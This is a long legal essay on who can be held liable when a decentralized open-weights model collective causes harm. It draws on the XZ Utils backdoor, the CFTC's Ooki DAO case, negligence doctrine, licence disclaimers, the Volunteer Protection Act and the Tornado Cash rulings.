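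The project had a long commit history, a genuine signing key and a hosting account with years of activity, but they all led only to the name JiaT75. The commit history was also incomplete, because JiaT75 had put the code that activated the backdoor only in the packaged download. Most of the account's changes were stamped with China's time zone, and a few with an Eastern European one. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the account, though according to Choi, security researchers suspect that hackers in Eastern Europe or the Middle East invented the persona.

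If the backdoor had caused losses, a John Doe suit would probably have led claimants only to an email account and a VPN. They could easily have found Collin, but he was the attackers' first target. A collective can reduce this risk by requiring two maintainers to approve every release, at least one of whom has proved their identity to the group. This precaution is more important for weights because they are harder to inspect than code, where a reviewer can at least read each instruction.

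### The settlement with bZeroX's founders

A regulator can sometimes sue the group itself without first identifying its members. The CFTC did this in September 2022 when it sued Ooki DAO, which had taken over lending software from the company bZeroX in August 2021 under its earlier name, bZx DAO.

American law allows firms to offer the general public bets with borrowed money on digital currencies, as bZx did, only on a registered exchange. Firms that take the orders must also check who their customers are. Neither bZeroX nor Ooki DAO had registered, and bZeroX had advertised the absence of identity checks. The CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, and a lawsuit against Ooki DAO on the same day (CFTC, 2022).

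Under the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, bZeroX and its two founders agreed to pay $250,000, jointly and severally, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was a little under half of the roughly $550,000 in fees that the company reported collecting. The founders also had to leave the DAO, stop voting their tokens and help the CFTC with its case against the group, including by handing over documents and testifying. Identifying a group's former leaders can therefore give a regulator witnesses against the group as well as a penalty.

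The CFTC held Bean and Kistner responsible for the period before the transfer because they had controlled the company. For the period afterwards, it held them responsible as members of a for-profit association who had voted their tokens. One of the agency's commissioners objected to the second theory in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (Mersinger, 2022), pointing out that it rested on three cases between private parties, two about contracts and one about a fall that broke someone's leg.

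Mersinger imagined two token holders facing a vote on a question unrelated to the law. Only the holder who votes becomes liable for everything the DAO does wrong. People would learn not to vote, even for a proposal to obey the law. She would have held the founders liable under the statute's rule on aiding and abetting, which requires that a person knew of the wrongdoing and intentionally helped. In a model collective, that rule would cover a maintainer who knowingly helped to publish an unlawful model but not a contributor who had only voted on its name.

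### Serving papers through a chat box

Before a case can proceed, the defendant has to receive the court papers. The CFTC could not find an office, a postal address or anyone authorized to accept documents for Ooki DAO. So it sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted them in the DAO's online forum, and asked the federal court in San Francisco to treat this as valid service. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, described the chat box as a pop-up messenger that visitors opened by clicking an icon. Judge William Orrick approved the request on 3 October 2022.

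Four outside groups then asked to be heard: the DeFi Education Fund, a community of lawyers and developers called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, both later defendants in the Lido case. They argued that a DAO is a technology and that suing it is like suing the internet. They also said that the CFTC should have served individual token holders, or sued John Does and used subpoenas to identify them.

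Orrick rejected these arguments in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The founders had once used administrator keys to change the software and control its funds. Token holders now voted on how to use the same keys, so there was a group of people to sue. The group met California's test for an unincorporated association, and the CFTC could sue it without naming its members.

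To decide whether the chat box was good enough, Orrick worked through the rules in order:

1. Federal procedure allows a claimant to serve an association in the way that state law provides.
2. In California the papers normally go to the association's registered agent or to an officer such as its president or treasurer. Ooki DAO had neither.
3. A judge can instead order delivery to one or more members, together with a copy by post to the last known address. Ooki DAO had never had an address that anyone could find.
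4. If no other rule fits, the judge can allow any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice".

The forum passed this last test because token holders used it to discuss proposals before voting on them. They had also discussed the lawsuit there and on Twitter and held an informal vote on how to respond, so it was hard to argue that the group did not know about it. Orrick thought a post on the defendant's own forum was more likely to reach it than a newspaper notice, which courts have long accepted as a last resort.

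At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Judge Orrick told the agency to serve them too, as a precaution. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that serving them met the California rule's requirement of delivery to members, but its address requirement remained impossible to meet. Bean and Kistner's lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals, not for the DAO.

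The order left it somewhat unclear who belonged to the group. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC had treated voters as members. Orrick reasoned that people who held a token without voting also seemed to belong to the DAO, since the point of holding one was to be able to vote. The uncertainty did not affect service, because the CFTC needed to notify only the group, but it would matter a great deal to anyone the agency later tried to collect from.

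A federal appeals court allowed service by email in 2002 on a business that gave the public no other way to reach it, and Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) notes that judges have since allowed plaintiffs to deliver papers as a digital token sent to the defendant's wallet. A lawyer suing the example collective would probably propose serving papers through its Discord server, the discussion page beside the model on the hosting site and any published email address. The request would be harder to justify if the maintainers had abandoned those channels before the lawsuit, because there would be little reason to think they would see the papers.

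### A judgment against an absent defendant

Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so on 8 June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant has received the papers and does not respond. He explained in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that the statute imposes duties on any "person" and defines the word to include associations. Ooki DAO was an association, so it could break the law.

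On the facts in the complaint, which a court accepts as true after a default, the DAO had committed three violations. It had offered the leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to check its customers' identities. The maximum penalty was $214,514 for each:

3 × $214,514 = $643,542

Orrick also had to establish that he had jurisdiction over a group with no location. Because the statute allows service anywhere in the country, the DAO needed ties only to the United States as a whole. Token holders had voted there, and the founders had promoted the software from there. Someone suing a model collective for negligence under state law would normally have to show a connection with that state, which is harder when the maintainers live abroad and have only put a file on the internet.

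Ooki DAO's members had a reason not to appear in court. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, told Blockworks in *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who defended the DAO in court would establish themselves as a member and might then be personally liable. But if nobody appears, the regulator wins without having to prove its case. Lido's token holders later tried to avoid both problems by paying a separate company to argue for them.

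Shearman (2022) reports that the objectors complained the CFTC had chosen a form of service likely to end in default, so that token holders would never get to challenge its theory of personal liability. Orrick replied that the DAO knew about the case and could have appeared, so its absence was a strategic decision. This reply is fair to the group but less fair to a member with a few tokens, who would have had to pay a lawyer and take on a risk for everyone else's benefit.

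The decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, although CFTC (2023) called it "precedent-setting". A default judgment also carries less weight than a contested one because nobody tests the facts. Orrick declined to adopt the detailed findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted. He also wrote, mistakenly, that the founders had admitted running the platform unlawfully. They had settled without admitting anything but had agreed that the CFTC could treat its findings as true in later cases it brought, so the mistake probably changed nothing, though an opposing lawyer would have pointed it out. The ruling that a DAO is a person under the statute deserves more weight than an ordinary default because lawyers for the four outside groups had argued the point at length.

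### Closing the website

Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023), Ooki DAO had to stop its unlawful business and take down the web pages through which it offered the trades. Orrick did not depend on the DAO to comply. Any company in the United States that hosted its pages or registered its domain names, and that received notice of the judgment, had to do three things:

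- remove the pages within its control
- preserve documents about the site and any close copy of it
- tell the CFTC about other sites that the DAO ran

The companies were not parties to the case. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the defendant, its agents and anyone who knowingly helps it to disobey. A host might argue that merely storing a page is not helping, but no host appeared in court to do so. If a court issued a similar order against a model collective, a host abroad could ignore it, but an American hosting site that received a copy of the order would have to delete the weights or risk a fight over contempt of court, even if no one had identified a single maintainer.

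### Collecting the money

It is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the $643,542. GRIP's *Questions linger as 'precedent setting' lawsuit orders Ooki DAO shut down* asked at the time how anyone gets a DAO to pay. In his order on service, Orrick wrote that it was not clear the CFTC could make individual token holders pay a sum it sought from the treasury. His doubt fits poorly with the agency's earlier settlement, which treated two voting members as liable for the DAO's debts.

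How a creditor collects from a collective's treasury depends on who controls the tokens. If an exchange holds them for the collective, the court can order the exchange to hand them over, much as it would a bank. Some tokens that track the dollar have an issuer that can freeze them at any address. If the maintainers hold the tokens in their own wallet, the court has to act through the people who have the keys. It can order them to sign a transfer and can fine or jail those who refuse.

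Suppose the example collective's wallet requires signatures from three of its five maintainers, and only two of them live in the United States. The court can force those two to sign, but the claimant can't collect the $200,000 until she finds a third who is willing to sign or whom a court can force to. If two signatures were enough, she could collect the whole treasury.

The maintainers could also empty the wallet during the case. The US Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for damages. The claimant would need a state law that allows a freeze, or a claim to the particular tokens in the treasury. Statutes often let regulators ask for a freeze at the outset. English judges have wider powers and can freeze assets worldwide before trial, even when the defendants are "persons unknown". In 2022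 the High Court allowed a victim of cryptocurrency fraud to serve such defendants by sending a token to their wallets.

An American judgment is also hard to enforce against a maintainer who lives elsewhere. English courts will generally enforce it only if the defendant was in the United States when the case began, had agreed to the court's authority, or argued the merits of the case. This gives a maintainer in London another reason not to appear. A German court can refuse to recognize a default judgment if the defendant did not receive the first papers properly and in time to prepare a defence, and a defendant served through a chat box could raise that objection. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a regulator's fine may be even harder to enforce abroad than the claimant's damages.

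### The CFTC's change of policy

The CFTC has since moved towards the view of Mersinger, who had called the Ooki case "regulation by enforcement", meaning that the agency was making new rules by suing people. According to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, the new chairman, Michael Selig, said in his first month that he intended to end the practice. Yatter, Young and Federico (2026) report that David Miller, his enforcement director, announced in March 2026 that the agency would concentrate on fraud and market integrity. The CFTC did not allege fraud in the Ooki case, so it would be less likely to bring a similar case today.

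Selig has also told staff to write guidance on when developers of software that never holds customers' assets must register with the agency, as Willkie's *CFTC Chair's Speech Hints at Innovation-Friendly Policies* (2026) describes. He has asked them to consider rules that might let firms offer some leveraged cryptocurrency trades to the public outside a registered exchange. Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* reports that the agency turned to its existing powers over cryptocurrency after the Clarity Act stalled in Congress.

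None of these steps reverses Orrick's rulings on service or on what counts as an association. State attorneys general and private claimants can still cite those rulings, and they don't have to follow the CFTC's priorities.

### What an order can do about a released model

The Ooki software ran on a blockchain, so its code could stay there after the website was gone. Orrick ordered the site's removal anyway, because the public used it to reach the software. A model's page on a hosting site serves a similar purpose. Most people download weights from the best-known source, and many will not look further if it disappears.

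The comparison with Ooki stops holding once someone has downloaded the model, because the copy runs without the collective. Ooki's customers needed a working market with a pool of other people's money to borrow from. A judge could order the example collective's five maintainers to stop sharing the file peer-to-peer, but not strangers whom no one can identify.

A court order is more useful against what the collective has not yet done. A court can forbid the maintainers from publishing the next version or spending the treasury on more training, and it can require them to post a warning where users will see it. It can also make them keep the training logs and chat records that the claimant will need to show who approved the release.

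## Holding individual contributors liable for careless work

If the example collective is a non-profit association, the claimant must prove that particular people were at fault to recover the $700,000 its treasury cannot pay. The usual claim is negligence, which means carelessly harming someone to whom one owed a duty. The law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

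Whether contributors are liable depends in large part on how the loss happened. Suppose a small company built a health app on the collective's model, and the app told a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The overdose damaged her liver. She claims $900,000, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $300,000 for pain and suffering. The company has gone bankrupt, so her lawyer turns to the people who made the model.

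### What she has to prove

Negligence has four elements, and she must prove all of them against each person she sues:

1. Duty: the law required this person to take care not to harm people in her position.
2. Breach: the person took less care than the law required.
3. Causation: the carelessness led to her injury, and closely enough for it to be fair to make the person pay.
4. Damage: she suffered a kind of harm that negligence law compensates.

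The difficulty moves from one element to another depending on the job the contributor did.

| Contributor | Possible carelessness | Weakest point in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned the data | skipped an agreed filter and left in false medical advice | showing that this batch, among 1.5 trillion tokens, produced the answer |
| Donated computing power | ran the training program without asking what the model was for | almost everything except the injury |
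| Merged a change | approved code that removed the training on dangerous medical questions | showing that the old version would have answered safely |
| Pressed publish | released the model after it failed a safety test | the app company's decision to use it for medical advice |

### Losses that are only financial

People generally owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct could physically injure, whether or not they are paid for it. A court would probably start from that rule in the liver case, although a judge can decide on policy grounds that a whole class of people owes no duty.

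If a bookkeeping app built on the same model had lost her $900,000 without injuring her, the claim would probably fail at this first element. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage facility in Los Angeles recover the income they lost when thousands of residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Courts make exceptions for some close relationships. The users who sued the bZx DAO had at least deposited money with its protocol, but someone who uses an app built on a free model usually has no dealings with the model's maintainers.

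English courts compensate financial loss from careless advice mainly when the adviser took on responsibility to the person relying on it. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so it normally doesn't cover carelessness that causes only financial loss.

Ramakrishnan calls the American version of this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". In his example, a developer's negligence causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. A human seller who did the same would have committed fraud, but under existing doctrine the developer owes the customer no duty. He wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Until courts accept this, fraud victims will have difficulty holding a volunteer contributor liable for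 negligence.

### How much care was enough

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, wrote the test for carelessness as an inequality. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a $2,000 test would have removed a 1% chance of a $900,000 injury, the expected loss was $9,000, and skipping the test was careless. Jurors rarely do such sums, but lawyers argue about the same three quantities.

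Withholding a model is also a precaution, and its burden includes what honest users would lose. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it lets courts weigh these benefits. Maintainers have to take precautions before release because nobody can recall published weights. He adds that anyone with modest technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards away afterwards. Maintainers might reply that a model no more capable than dozens already online adds little danger.

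The claimant may not have the training logs or the money for experts. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. His rule would work well against a company, which answers for all its employees' mistakes. Against a collective, the claimant would still need to show which of 45 people made the mistake. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1944, in the case of a patient who had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him. The claimant's lawyer could ask for the same treatment of the five maintainers, but the court would have to extend a rule that has been applied mostly in hospitals.

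### Whose act mattered

To establish causation, the claimant normally has to show that she would not have been injured if the defendant had taken proper care. She has almost no chance of showing this against a donor of computing power. If the 200 donors contributed equally, each supplied 0.5% of the total, and the model would have been practically the same without any one of them.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. In 1948 the California Supreme Court considered a case in which two hunters had both fired carelessly towards a companion and one had hit him in the eye. It required each hunter to prove that he had not fired that shot. In 1980 the same court let a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug sue its manufacturers for damages in proportion to their market shares. Neither rule helps much here, because donors who ran the program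 as instructed did nothing careless.

A data cleaner's mistake is easiest to trace when the model repeats a passage word for word. If a patient's medical record appeared once in the training data and the model reproduces it, the project's logs may show who let it through. But the harm is likely to be distress, and negligence law compensates emotional harm without physical injury only in narrow circumstances. Bad dosage advice is harder to trace because thousands of documents could have contributed to it.

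A merged change usually leaves better evidence, since an expert can compare the model with and without it. The comparison may take minutes if the change was to the software that runs the model, but if it was to how the collective trained the model, a full comparison could mean repeating the training, which would cost far more than the claim is worth.

### Misuse and changes by other people

A business that lost money to a phishing email written with WormGPT would struggle to sue the EleutherAI volunteers who built GPT-J, the model underlying WormGPT. The business's loss was purely financial, a stranger had altered the model, and criminals had sent the email.

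American courts are wary of holding people liable for supplying something ordinary that a customer then misuses. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and thinks it implausible to hold the developer liable just for releasing it. He takes a similar view of the developer's liability when a university negligently fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, if the developer had no reason to expect carelessness. But he disagrees with people in the industry who, he says, think developers should never be liable for misuse.

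A criminal's intervention does not always end a claim. Choi cites a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court held that hackers' crimes did not shield a company from liability for a data breach, because it could have foreseen an attack. A maintainer whose own tests had shown the model writing working malware on request would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. The maintainer also could not blame the model in California, which, Ramakrishnan notes, now prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

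In the liver case, the maintainers would say that the app company chose to give medical advice and should have tested its product for that purpose. A prominent warning against medical use would strengthen their argument. If they had advertised the model as a medical assistant, they could hardly make this argument.

### What an "as is" clause does

Most open-source projects try to avoid liability through their licences. Under the MIT licence, users receive the software "as is", without any warranty, and the "authors or copyright holders" are not liable for any claim arising from it. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, contributors are not liable to licensees for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise or the contributor has agreed otherwise in writing.

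These clauses help protect the maintainers against claims by someone who downloads the model. If the app company sued them because the model was unreliable, the maintainers could reply that the company had accepted those terms when it took the model. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law, particularly when the loss is purely financial, and that broad licence disclaimers have left users with little or no remedy.

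The injured claimant, unlike the app company, never downloaded the model and may not have known it existed. A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, so the app company could not give up her right to sue by accepting a licence. The Apache clause also covers only claims by the licensee. Her lawyer would still need to read the app's own terms, because the company may have asked her to release its suppliers from liability as well.

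A licence's liability exclusions have limits even against a downloader. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that an agreement generally cannot release someone from liability for future gross negligence. In England, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but this rule may not apply to volunteers who are not in business. German law restricts liability exclusions in standard terms, though under section 521 of the Civil Code a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. If a German court treats a free download as a gift, that section may give the publisher some of the protection that the licence fails to provide.

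The licence may not protect a donor of computing power from liability. The MIT licence protects "authors or copyright holders", and the donor is probably neither. Apache defines a contributor as someone who has submitted a work of authorship, and it is doubtful that a batch of rounded numerical changes counts as one. A collective can easily fix this by naming computing donors in its terms, at least for claims by people who accept those terms.

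### Donated code, food and blood

In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi begins the case for holding code donors liable with charitable immunity, a rule that once protected charities from most tort claims. Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, and by 1938 it had spread to forty states. From the 1940s most states abandoned it, partly because judges saw no reason an injured person should bear the cost of someone else's good works, and partly because charities could now buy liability insurance.

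Choi argues in a later essay, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), that the supposed immunity of open models rests on the same discredited idea. He thinks the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open. A volunteer's good intentions and the public benefit of the release do not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

He uses food donors as an example of a group that legislatures chose to help. As charitable immunity disappeared, lawmakers feared that shops and restaurants would throw food away to avoid being sued. California passed a law to protect donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. In 1996 Congress gave limited immunity to people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, with an exception for harm caused by gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

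A few courts treated infected blood like defective food and imposed liability without fault. Most courts disagreed, and nearly every state passed a law that ruled out strict liability but allowed negligence claims. The laws were meant to keep an essential service going when doctors could not detect every infection. Choi recounts that the laws may also have made blood banks slower to adopt safer methods. Researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s, but it was not commonly used until the early 1980s.

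The comparison with blood donation is strongest for maintainers, who, like blood banks, receive what others contribute, decide whether it is good enough and pass it on. It is weaker for individual contributors. Choi acknowledges that patients have mostly sued hospitals and blood banks, not individual donors, who seldom have enough money to be worth suing. He would still impose a duty on individual code donors and add separate duties for hosting platforms.

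### Ordinary, professional or gross negligence

If contributors owe some duty of care, a court or legislature has to decide how strict it should be. Suppose that hardly any volunteer project tests its models on medical questions. A maintainer who also skipped the test would face a different result under each standard:

- Ordinary negligence: the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done. It may find that the usual practice is too lax and hold the maintainer liable.
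- Professional negligence: experts describe what competent people in the field normally do. The maintainer would probably win, because nobody else runs the test either.
- Gross negligence: only an extreme departure from reasonable care is enough, so an omission this common would almost certainly not qualify. Publishing after seeing the model recommend fatal doses might.

Choi prefers a professional or gross negligence standard for donated code. He leans towards the professional standard because he thinks donated code is more like donated blood than donated food, since skilled maintainers are scarce and bad contributions are hard to detect. This standard would stop jurors from choosing between programming methods on which experts disagree. If legislators would rather encourage donations, as they did with food, he thinks gross negligence would work better than a good-faith test, because a good-faith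 test needs established safety rules and software has few.

The professional standard has a serious weakness when applied to AI models. Open releases are so recent that there may be no settled custom, and some existing customs are poor. If projects such as Teutonic-I, which has no documented safety training, set the norm, contributors could defend themselves by showing that they followed it. Some courts recognised this danger in cases about blood banks and held that an entire profession's practice could be careless. A gross negligence standard is easier for volunteers to understand, since it mainly requires them not to ignore an obvious danger.

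### The case for leaving volunteers alone

Choi holds a minority position. He cites a 2024 review by Hamin, Brackett and Herr of proposals for software liability, which found that none of the articles examined supported including open-source developers. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy also placed responsibility on companies that sell finished products, not on the open-source developers whose components they use.

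The practical argument against liability is that it may drive volunteers away. They earn nothing from a release, so even a small risk of losing a house may outweigh the pleasure of taking part. Choi reports that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer, so one resignation can leave a widely used program with no one to repair it. When a programmer withdrew 17 lines of JavaScript in 2016, software broke across the internet. Choi also cites an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

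The history of food donation offers evidence for both sides. According to one account Choi cites, nobody had documented a lawsuit against a food donor as of 2006, but fear of liability had still kept Walmart from donating. This supports the view that people react to the possibility of a lawsuit even when the risk is tiny. It also suggests that a partial shield may be enough to reassure them.

Liability would also sometimes fall on the wrong people, as it might have on Lasse Collin after the XZ Utils attack. Making identifiable maintainers pay would give contributors a reason to hide their names. Most contributors who can be identified could not pay a large judgment anyway. Choi accepts that many are judgment-proof but thinks the duty still matters, because it could discourage casual work and give other claims a legal foundation.

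Opponents can add that the app company is better placed to prevent the harm and insure against it. The company knows patients will use the product, and it earns the money. Choi replies that maintainers often know best how their own code fails. I don't expect one answer to fit every fault.

Only the maintainers could have discovered that a contributor had planted false medical advice in the training data, while the company could easily have tested its own app on common medicines.

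Ramakrishnan identifies another drawback of liability. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies and volunteers alike a reason not to investigate or disclose what their models might do. A maintainer who runs a safety test and posts an alarming result has created evidence for a future claimant. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is inadequate by itself and that governments need rules that apply before release.

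### Weights as protected speech

A contributor might also invoke the First Amendment. American courts treat source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and a contributor could argue that weights do the same because researchers study them to learn how models work.

The argument has a precedent outside software. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who had relied on the book, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A maintainer could compare the model to that book, particularly if all the model did was give wrong information.

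But people also run code to get things done, and Choi finds that most courts give this functional use little protection. They usually ask whether a rule serves an important public purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. He quotes another law professor, Kyle Langvardt, who found that the government had won every software case in which the restriction on expression was incidental. Weights are probably harder to defend than source code because no one can read an idea directly from billions of numbers. A negligence claim based on a skipped safety test also has little to do with any opinion the maintainers wanted to express.

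Choi would still protect code that researchers publish as part of genuine academic work. Researchers could publish it on a separate platform marked for research, so that companies would not copy it into products by accident, and share riskier code only with credentialed researchers. Code that anyone can readily run outside research settings would not qualify, which would exclude most models on Hugging Face.

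Atkinson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. He is a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. He would hold open systems to the same standards as proprietary ones, exempting only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions, and he finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. But much of his legal argument concerns copyright, privacy and broken contracts, so it only indirectly supports a claim over a physical injury.

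Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would go much further and exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems from liability, even though openness may make misuse more likely. The example collective would qualify if it gave its model away and published everything needed to reproduce it. Calling itself a research project would not alone qualify it for Choi's or Atkinson's exemption.

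### The Volunteer Protection Act

Congress already holds many volunteers to something close to a gross-negligence standard. Under the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Volunteer Protection* (2020), volunteers for a non-profit organization are not liable for ordinary carelessness while acting within their responsibilities. They remain liable for gross negligence, recklessness, deliberate or criminal misconduct, and "conscious, flagrant indifference" to another person's rights or safety. The claimant can still sue the organization.

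The federal law goes further than California's shield for members of non-profit associations, which does not cover members' own wrongful conduct. It overrides weaker state protections, but a state can opt out for cases in its own courts where every party is a citizen of that state. States can also make the protection conditional on insurance or another secure source of compensation.

An unregistered group can probably qualify. The statute covers organizations with federal charitable tax status and any other not-for-profit organization that is "organized and conducted for public benefit" and operates primarily for charitable, civic, educational, religious, welfare or health purposes. The latter definition does not mention registration, and the statute's findings refer to "voluntary associations". A collective with a written purpose and some rules could more easily prove that it is an organization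 than one with only a Discord server. The list of purposes does not include scientific research, so the collective would probably have to describe its work as educational or charitable.

The pay limit is likely to exclude more people. A volunteer may receive no more than $500 a year in pay, or in anything of value given instead of pay, apart from reasonable expenses. Someone who receives tokens worth $40 a month gets $480 a year and qualifies, but would lose the protection if the tokens were worth 5% more, which would bring the total to $504. If a collective shares its income among its maintainers, they would lose the protection regardless of the amount, because the collective would no longer be a non-profit organization.

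### One maintainer and one donor of computing power

Suppose that two weeks before the release, a contributor posted test results in the collective's chat showing that the model had recommended dangerous doses in response to 30 of 200 questions about medicines. One maintainer replied that nobody should use the model for medicine anyway, and published it without a warning.

The claimant has a serious case against this maintainer. The injury was physical, the danger was known, and a warning would have been easy to give. She must still show that a warning or a delay would have prevented the overdose, perhaps with evidence that the app company read the documentation of the models it used. If the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer, she must also prove gross negligence or worse. Ignoring that test result might be enough. If nobody had run the test, the Volunteer Protection Act would probably bar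 her claim.

Suppose the jury finds gross negligence and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the maintainer and 70% to the bankrupt app company. Under both the federal act and California law, the maintainer owes only a proportionate share of the damages for pain and suffering, but California makes each defendant jointly liable for the economic loss:

30% × $300,000 + $600,000 = $690,000

Any money she has already collected from the treasury for the same losses would reduce that figure. The maintainer could seek a contribution from the app company but would be unlikely to get much because the company is bankrupt. The claimant would lose the company's $210,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering.

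The donor of computing power lent a machine, ran the standard program and never saw the test results. The claimant cannot point to a careless act or show that the model would have been safer without this donor. She might not learn the donor's name, because a judge applying the *Dendrite* or *Cahill* test would first require evidence supporting her claim. It might not matter whether the Volunteer Protection Act treats lending a machine as performing a service, since there is no negligence to excuse.

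Her case would be much stronger if the donor had submitted corrupted updates to plant the dangerous advice. The network's records might link those updates to the donor's account, and no volunteer protection covers deliberate harm. She would still have to identify the person behind the pseudonym.

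## When developers say they no longer control the software

A maintainer who is sued may argue that nobody has controlled the model since its release, and that people should not have to pay for the misuse of something they can neither change nor withdraw. Cryptocurrency developers have made this argument for years, because they can publish blockchain programs that nobody can alter afterwards. An American appeals court accepted a version of it in 2024, six months after a Dutch court rejected it. Prosecutors in New York plan to contest it at a second trial in April 2027.

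### Pools that nobody can close

Tornado Cash is a "mixer" on the Ethereum blockchain. Users pay a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to another wallet, so people reading the public ledger cannot easily match the two payments. Some users wanted to hide donations or salaries, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) explains that the developers could at first update the pools, but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to change or delete them.

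Other parts of the software could still be changed, including a register of middlemen called relayers. A new wallet needs Ether to pay the network's fee for a withdrawal, but sending Ether to it would leave a trace, so a relayer pays the fee instead. The network's fee, the relayer's own fee and the register's fee all come out of the withdrawal. The register's fee goes to holders of the project's TORN token who have locked up their tokens to vote.

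The US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. Six users sued, including a man who had donated to Ukraine through it because he feared Russian hackers. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. He concluded that Tornado Cash's pools are not property because nobody can keep anyone out of them.

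The Treasury also argued that its own regulations counted contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties and that a user of the pools deals only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine's owner can unplug it. Willett also thought that a service involves human effort and that the pools were more like tools people use to provide one.

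The ruling covers only the contracts that nobody can change. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that the Treasury could sanction. The law firm BCLP points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the ruling's reasoning probably would not apply to them. The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026).

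Weights on strangers' computers resemble the pools because nobody can shut them down. But Willett distinguished the pools from patents and copyrights, which have owners. A collective that publishes its model under a licence is usually claiming rights of that kind, so it could not easily also claim that the weights belong to no one. The ruling also concerned what the government could do to the software and did not excuse the people who wrote it.

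### The prosecution of Roman Storm

In 2023, federal prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges, arguing partly that he had never controlled users' funds. She refused in 2024. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, she read the money-transmitting statute as requiring only that a defendant play some role in transferring funds.

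In *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*, the advocacy group Coin Center objected that 2019 guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau had led developers to believe their legal duties depended on whether they controlled customers' money. The complaint is fair against the charge of failing to register with the bureau, and the law firm Steptoe notes that prosecutors later dropped that charge. It is weaker against the remaining charge, that Storm, the developer, knowingly helped to transmit criminal money, which Coin Center itself conceded might stand.

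After a four-week trial in August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. The prosecution's evidence of control concerned the business around the pools:

- **Interface and infrastructure.** According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the founders paid for critical infrastructure and promoted the service. Most users reached the pools through a website.
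- **Fees and profits.** The founders cashed out more than $12 million.
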